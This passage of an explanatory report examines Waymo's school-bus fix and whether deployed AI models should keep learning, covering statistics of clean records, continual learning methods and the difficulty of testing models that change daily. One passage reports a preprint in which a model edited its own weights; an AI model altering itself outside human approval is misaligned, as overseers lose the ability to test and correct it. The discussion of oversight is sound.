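Whether Waymo's November update generalised depends on which error it was supposed to correct. If the error was moving off to avoid blocking a bus, nobody outside Waymo can say whether the update covers all such cases. But a child getting off a bus needs protection from any car that fails to stop, and if the error is defined that broadly, the update did not generalise. This was predictable from the filing, which attributed only 12 citations to the fault when there had been 19 violations in Austin alone.

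Locality would mean that the cars still get out of the way when they should. One useful test would put a fire engine behind a car waiting for a school bus, and another would check that the car doesn't block an ordinary city bus. Waymo's filing contains no results from such tests. They matter because the original fault began as a side effect of a change to something else.

### How long a clean record has to be

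Suppose that violations occur independently at an average rate of λ per school week. The chance of a clean record over *t* weeks is then

$$P(\text{no violations}) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

This falls to 5% when *t* is about 3/λ, which is the rule of three applied to time. The table shows how long a clean record must be to rule out various rates with 95% confidence.

| Rate to rule out in Austin | Clean school weeks needed |
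|---|---|
| 1.5 a week, as in autumn 2025 | 2 |
| 0.9 a week, as from mid-November to mid-January | just over 3 |
| 0.15 a week, a tenth of the autumn rate | 20 |
| 1 in a school year of 36 weeks | 108, or three school years |

Two weeks without a violation would have suggested that something had changed, but that was far too short a time to show that the problem was solved. About 20 school weeks passed between the end of March and Waymo's statement in November 2026. If there were no violations in Austin during that time, the rate had very probably fallen by at least 90%. That is good evidence of a real improvement, though the true rate could still be about five violations per school year.

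But Waymo's statement was about citations, and not every violation leads to one. The 22 September incident in Waymo's own filing brought no citation, and most of what happens around a bus without a camera goes unrecorded. Austin has cameras on its buses, so its clean record is more informative than one from a city without them.

The number of weeks is also a poor measure of risk unless we know how many stopped school buses the cars encountered. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo how often each vehicle had encountered one, but neither the recall filing nor the query summary gives a figure. If the Austin fleet encountered 1,000 a week, 20 weeks without an error would put the error rate below about 1.5 in 10,000 encounters. If it encountered only 100 a week, perhaps because Waymo had begun to route cars away from schools, the limit would be about 1.5 in 1,000.

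A clean record also applies only to the software that produced it. A routine release introduced the fault that Waymo described, so the months without a citation are weaker evidence about later versions.

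## Whether deployed systems should go on learning

Waymo's engineers had to find a fault, write a fix and install it on every car. Many researchers instead want systems to learn from mistakes while people are using them, which they call continual learning. Bell, Quarantiello and colleagues define it in *The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* as the ability to acquire, retain and refine knowledge over time. A deployed system would have to learn from its own use without losing what it already knew. An assistant that learned the laptop limit this week but forgot the delivery charges would meet only part of the definition.

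### What changes after a complaint

In the strict sense that matters here, the system's weights change. If $w_t$ stands for the weights on day *t* and $e_t$ for what happened in use that day, an update rule *U* produces the next day's weights:

$$w_{t+1} = U(w_t, e_t)$$

A memory file adds text to a store without changing the weights *w*. Periodic retraining does change them, but only when the developer decides to build a new version. Suppose a customer complains on Monday about the wrong limit for a refurbished laptop.

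| Method | What the complaint changes | When it can help other customers |
|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | The weights of the model in use | After the next update, perhaps the same day |
| Memory file | Text that the software can add to the input | As soon as a search finds the note |
| Periodic retraining | The training data for a later model | When the developer releases that model |

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) reports that the most common way to add a lot of new data is to discard the old network and train another from scratch on the old and new data together. For a large language model, that can cost millions of dollars each time.

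Retraining gives the operator a fixed model to test. A developer guide from Snowflake, a data company, uses invented loan applications to show the usual precaution. The current model was trained on applications from weeks 0 to 9, and the new one on those from weeks 3 to 12. The operator then tests both on applications from weeks 16 to 19 and switches to the new model only if it does significantly better.

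### The argument for changing the weights

The case for continual learning runs as follows:

1. People become competent at a job largely through experience of doing it.
2. Developers cannot foresee all of that experience and put it into training.
3. Notes and prompts cannot hold everything that experience teaches.
4. So a system that is to do a whole job must change its weights in use.

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay from June 2026, Patel supports the first step by noting that employers often say new staff take six months or more to become a net benefit. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks the term "continual learning" is odd. "All learning is continual," he says in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an interview with him and Khurram Javed, his co-founder at the company Oak Lab.

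In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026), Dupoux, LeCun and Malik write that models learn "essentially nothing" once deployed. They argue that a larger training set cannot fix this because real life always contains new cases and keeps changing. In their similar "big world hypothesis", Sutton and Javed claim that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent must keep updating its approximations.

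Patel adds a practical reason. Reinforcement learning works best when a developer can run thousands of attempts at the same task in identical copies of a simulator. That is possible for a software project, but nobody can rerun an election campaign to find out which decision won it.

These are good reasons to expect gaps in any model's training. They don't yet show that the weights must change, because the retailer can fill its gap with one sentence in the prompt. So the argument for changing the weights depends mostly on what notes can hold.

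In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Patel describes a series of students learning the saxophone. Each has never played before, reads the previous student's notes, tries to play, and adds more notes. It seems unlikely that any of them would become a good player, since much of the skill can't be put into words. But every student in the example is a beginner, and a pretrained model reading notes about a new office may be more like a trained musician reading notes about a new piece. Tests with the board game *Earthborne Rangers* are consistent with both views, since a long guide helped earlier models only a little, while some newer models do improve with practice.

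Patel also objects to keeping the whole history instead of notes. The stored history grows with every user, whereas people compress what they learn, and he thinks compression helps them generalise. He estimates that 30–50% of a developer's computation goes into running models for users. Running them shows what mistakes they make in real jobs, but almost none of that computation improves the models.

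### The argument for leaving them alone

Patel sets out the opposing case too:

1. Training happens once, and its cost is spread over billions of sessions, so it can be inefficient.
2. Developers can therefore train the common skills in advance.
3. A model can learn the rest within a session, if its context window can hold months of experience.
4. So the weights don't have to change in use.

The first step is persuasive for common skills. If teaching a model to fill in spreadsheets costs $10 million and a billion sessions use the skill, the cost is one cent per session. But spreading the cost doesn't help with knowledge that only one company needs. If the retailer's assistant answers 20 questions a day about refurbished laptops, the same $10 million spread over a year comes to about $1,400 per question.

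In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) argued that developers' efforts to "bake in" skills such as using a web browser or Excel are a sign that they are not close to a human-like learner, which could pick up those skills on the job. That may be right, but it doesn't show that the approach will fail commercially, since a customer who needs a spreadsheet has no reason to care when the model learned to make one.

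The long-context step is more plausible than it first appears. A new employee works about 1,040 hours in six months of full-time work, which comes to about 2.1 million words at Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour. Transformer reports that several models already have context windows of 1 million to 2 million tokens, so those words would nearly fit in the largest windows.

Screenshots, video and the output of software tools fill a context window much faster than words do. Even when everything fits, a model may not use it well. Patel also quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that performance may degrade when a model trained on short contexts has to use long ones. Asawa and colleagues found that even models with their full history relied too much on recent problems and too little on older ones that were still relevant.

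Unlike one long context, changes to shared weights could also, in principle, combine the different things that a million copies of a model learn. This benefit matters more to the model's developer than to the retailer, whose return rules are of no use to other shops.

Some people think the dispute matters less than it sounds. Transformer quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, who expects further scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the more modest claim that language models would transform the world even without continual learning. That could be true even if Patel is right that they can't do whole jobs without it.

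### The prediction for 2026

In August 2025, Amodei said that Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was less difficult than it seems. Transformer reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

By early December 2026, no developer appears to have announced a general assistant whose weights learn from its daily use without losing earlier abilities. Patel's August essay still treated the era of continual learning as still to come. On the public evidence, the prediction has not come true, though its standard of "satisfying" is vague and a company could have a working system that it hasn't released.

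The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment that researchers at the University of Illinois and five other universities published in November. They gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, a set of graded mathematics answers and a workspace without training tools. The model could try an edit up to 20 times before submitting or withdrawing it.

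Five of the eight reported sessions ended in a withdrawal. The best edit raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, and another gained 4 points. But continual learning is meant to accumulate gains, and these did not accumulate because every session started again from the original weights. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edits or made edits that broke them. Nobody seems to have replicated the work independently.

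Narrower systems have done better. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested continual learning on maintenance data from Bosch that covered 25 product configurations over five years. The models had to learn each new configuration without getting worse at those still in production, and Bosch's machines generate too much data to keep it all for retraining. Continual learning lowered cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives such as ordinary fine-tuning or a separate model for each configuration. However, a maintenance model has one well-defined job, and a machine breakdown is much clearer feedback than a customer's complaint.

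### Fast and slow memory

Some proposals copy a division of labour in the brain. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly, in groups of neurons that overlap relatively little, so a new memory does not overwrite everything else. The neocortex changes gradually, more like an artificial network in training.

Google's Titans design, first published in December 2024, adds a small memory module to a larger model. According to Transformer, the module changes its own weights whenever something surprising happens, while the main model stays frozen. Google's later Nested Learning is also inspired by the brain.

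If the retailer's assistant had such a module, a 14-day limit would count as a surprise when the model had predicted 30 days, and the module would change quickly. This would be continual learning only if the change lasted into later chats. The module would also have to separate new laptops from refurbished ones, because a fast update can overgeneralise just as a slow one can. If the main model never changes, everything the system learns has to fit in the small module. To copy the brain's arrangement fully, the system would also need a way to transfer lasting lessons from the fast part to the slow one.

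### Continual backpropagation

A network that trains for a very long time can lose the ability to learn anything new. Dohare and colleagues call this loss of plasticity. It differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses abilities it already had.

They demonstrated it by training image networks on a long series of small tasks, each of which required telling two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. The networks got up to 88% right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse. Many of the networks' units had become inactive or nearly identical to one another.

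Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps ordinary gradient descent and occasionally replaces a unit that contributes little. Each unit *i* has a usefulness score $u_i$, which the program updates at every step:

$$u_i \leftarrow 0.99\,u_i + 0.01\,|h_i| \sum_k |w_{ik}|$$

Here $h_i$ is the unit's output and $w_{ik}$ are the weights that carry it to the next layer. Among units old enough to be judged, the program picks the one with the lowest score, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. The new unit then has no effect on the network's answers until training changes its outgoing weights. In one experiment, the program replaced about one unit every 200 steps in a layer of 512.

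With this change, the image networks continued to learn well across 5,000 tasks. In another test, a network learned 100 categories of picture, five at a time. With ordinary training, its final accuracy was 5% below that of a network trained from scratch on all 100, and continual backpropagation removed this gap. It also helped a simulated ant-like robot keep adapting when the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps.

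All of these networks were small, because a systematic study of large language models would have cost far too much. A simpler method may also be enough. Weight decay alone often preserved much of the ability to learn. In *Experience Replay Addresses Loss of Plasticity in Continual Learning*, Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025) report that the loss of this ability disappeared in their tests when a transformer, the type of network behind language models, processed stored earlier examples.

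Sutton, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, says that the ideas behind continual backpropagation make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". The picture experiments can't establish that. In the test with 100 categories, the researchers kept training on the old ones to study plasticity separately from forgetting. The method's proven benefit is for a system that learns for years, and 12 corrections are very unlikely to exhaust a network's ability to learn.

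### Updating a few memory slots

To reduce forgetting, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, replaced one feed-forward layer of a language model with a table of a million memory slots. Each token uses only a few slots. Training on a new fact changes just 500 slots, and the rest of the model stays frozen.

The method has to find slots that matter for the new fact and little else. It gives slot *i* the score

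$$\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}\,\ln\frac{B+1}{b_i+1}$$

where $c_i$ is how often the new text uses the slot, *B* is the number of batches in a sample of general text, and $b_i$ is how many of those batches use it. Suppose *B* is 1,000. A slot that handles grammar might account for 5% of the use by the new text and appear in 900 of the general batches, for a score of 0.005. Another might account for only 1% but appear in just four general batches, which gives it a score of 0.053. The method would change the second slot first.

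Lin and colleagues taught 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, to models with 1.3 billion weights, then tested them on Natural Questions, a separate set of factual questions. Scores fell by 89% after full fine-tuning and by 71% with low-rank adapters, but by only 11% with sparse updates, which learned the new facts at least as well.

The method reduces damage more than it reduces the need for examples. For each fact, the researchers filled a training batch of 64 with different wordings of the same statement. They tested only factual learning, and acknowledge that retrieval is the natural solution for that today. They hope sparse updates will work for skills such as programming, where the right lesson is harder to look up.

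Natural Questions doesn't test the facts closest to a correction, either. Laptop return limits are rare in general text, so slots that are used for both new and refurbished laptops could get high scores, and changing them could make the answer about new laptops wrong. The retailer might reduce this risk by adding its correct answers about new laptops to the general sample, which would lower the shared slots' scores. The choice of sample affected forgetting in Lin and colleagues' experiments.

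A follow-up, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026), suggests that developers could add such memory to existing models. The team replaced three layers of a half-billion-weight Qwen model with memory layers, retrained the new layers on general instructions, and then taught the model new facts. Full fine-tuning made the model worse at predicting solutions to mathematics problems, while sparse updates caused less forgetting. The best way to choose slots depended on the set of facts, so an operator would have to test different methods on its own data.

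### Testing a model that changes every day

Even a method that never forgot anything would create a problem for the operator, because a test result applies to the weights that were tested, and further learning changes them. In a 2025 keynote, *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, the researcher Stephanie Chan points out that many techniques for evaluating and aligning models assume a single, unchanging base model.

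The retailer needed about 300 answers with no errors to show that its error rate on refurbished laptops was below one in 100. If the weights change every night, the retailer has to collect another 300 each morning, and 3,000 more if it also checks ten neighbouring products. A program could ask the questions and mark the answers, but it would only test subjects that someone had thought to include.

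Small risks also add up. Suppose each update has a 1% chance of introducing a serious error that the tests miss. The chance that at least one of *n* independent updates does so is $1 - 0.99^n$, which is about 4% for four updates a year and 92% for 250. A quarterly update would change more and so probably carry a higher risk, but staff would have three months to examine it.

Undoing a mistake is harder too. If staff discover on 20 March that an update on 3 March taught the assistant something false, they can restore the weights from 2 March, but they lose everything it has learned since. If the assistant stored what it learned in a memory file instead, they could delete the false entry and keep the rest.

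### Whose corrections to learn from

Customers' complaints are a poor source of corrections, because people object to answers they don't like, whether or not the answers are right. Suppose 1,000 customers ask how long they have to return a refurbished laptop, and the assistant correctly tells 980 of them 14 days but wrongly tells the other 20 that they have 30. If 5% of the 980 insist that the limit is longer, they produce 49 false corrections. The other 20 have no reason to object until the shop refuses a return. If half of them then complain, they produce 10 true corrections, so about 83% of all the corrections are false. This percentage rises as the assistant becomes more accurate.

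Two honest customers can also give contradictory corrections. Perhaps the website also lists laptops from another seller that allows 30 days, and neither customer mentions who sold theirs. If 60% of the corrections for the same question say 14 days and 40% say 30, and *p* is the model's probability for "14", the average loss is

$$-0.6 \ln p - 0.4 \ln(1-p)$$

This is lowest at *p* = 0.6. Perfect training would therefore produce an assistant that says "30 days" in four chats out of ten, whoever the seller is. The retailer could give each customer a separate adapter, but then one customer's correction would never help anyone else. The better solution is to put the seller's name in the model's input, which requires no continual learning.

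Something has to decide which experiences a system should learn from. Dupoux and colleagues propose a controller, System M, which would choose data and switch between learning by observation (System A) and learning by action (System B). Human experts now make most of those choices. According to The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don’t learn on their own*, the researchers would develop the controller over millions of simulated lifetimes, in simulators that run faster than real time and have realistic physics and social behaviour. If Sutton and Javed are right that no simulator comes close to the world's complexity, a controller developed this way might choose badly in real use.

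For now, a person can make the choice. The Illinois researchers want someone to approve every model that has edited itself, and the retailer could have staff check each day's corrections before any training. Such checks make continual learning safer, but slower and more like periodic retraining. Staff already know the return limit, so adding it to the prompt is quicker than changing the weights and easier to check. The case for changing a deployed model's weights is stronger for skills that nobody can write down, but staff will find it harder to judge whether those updates have taught the right thing.
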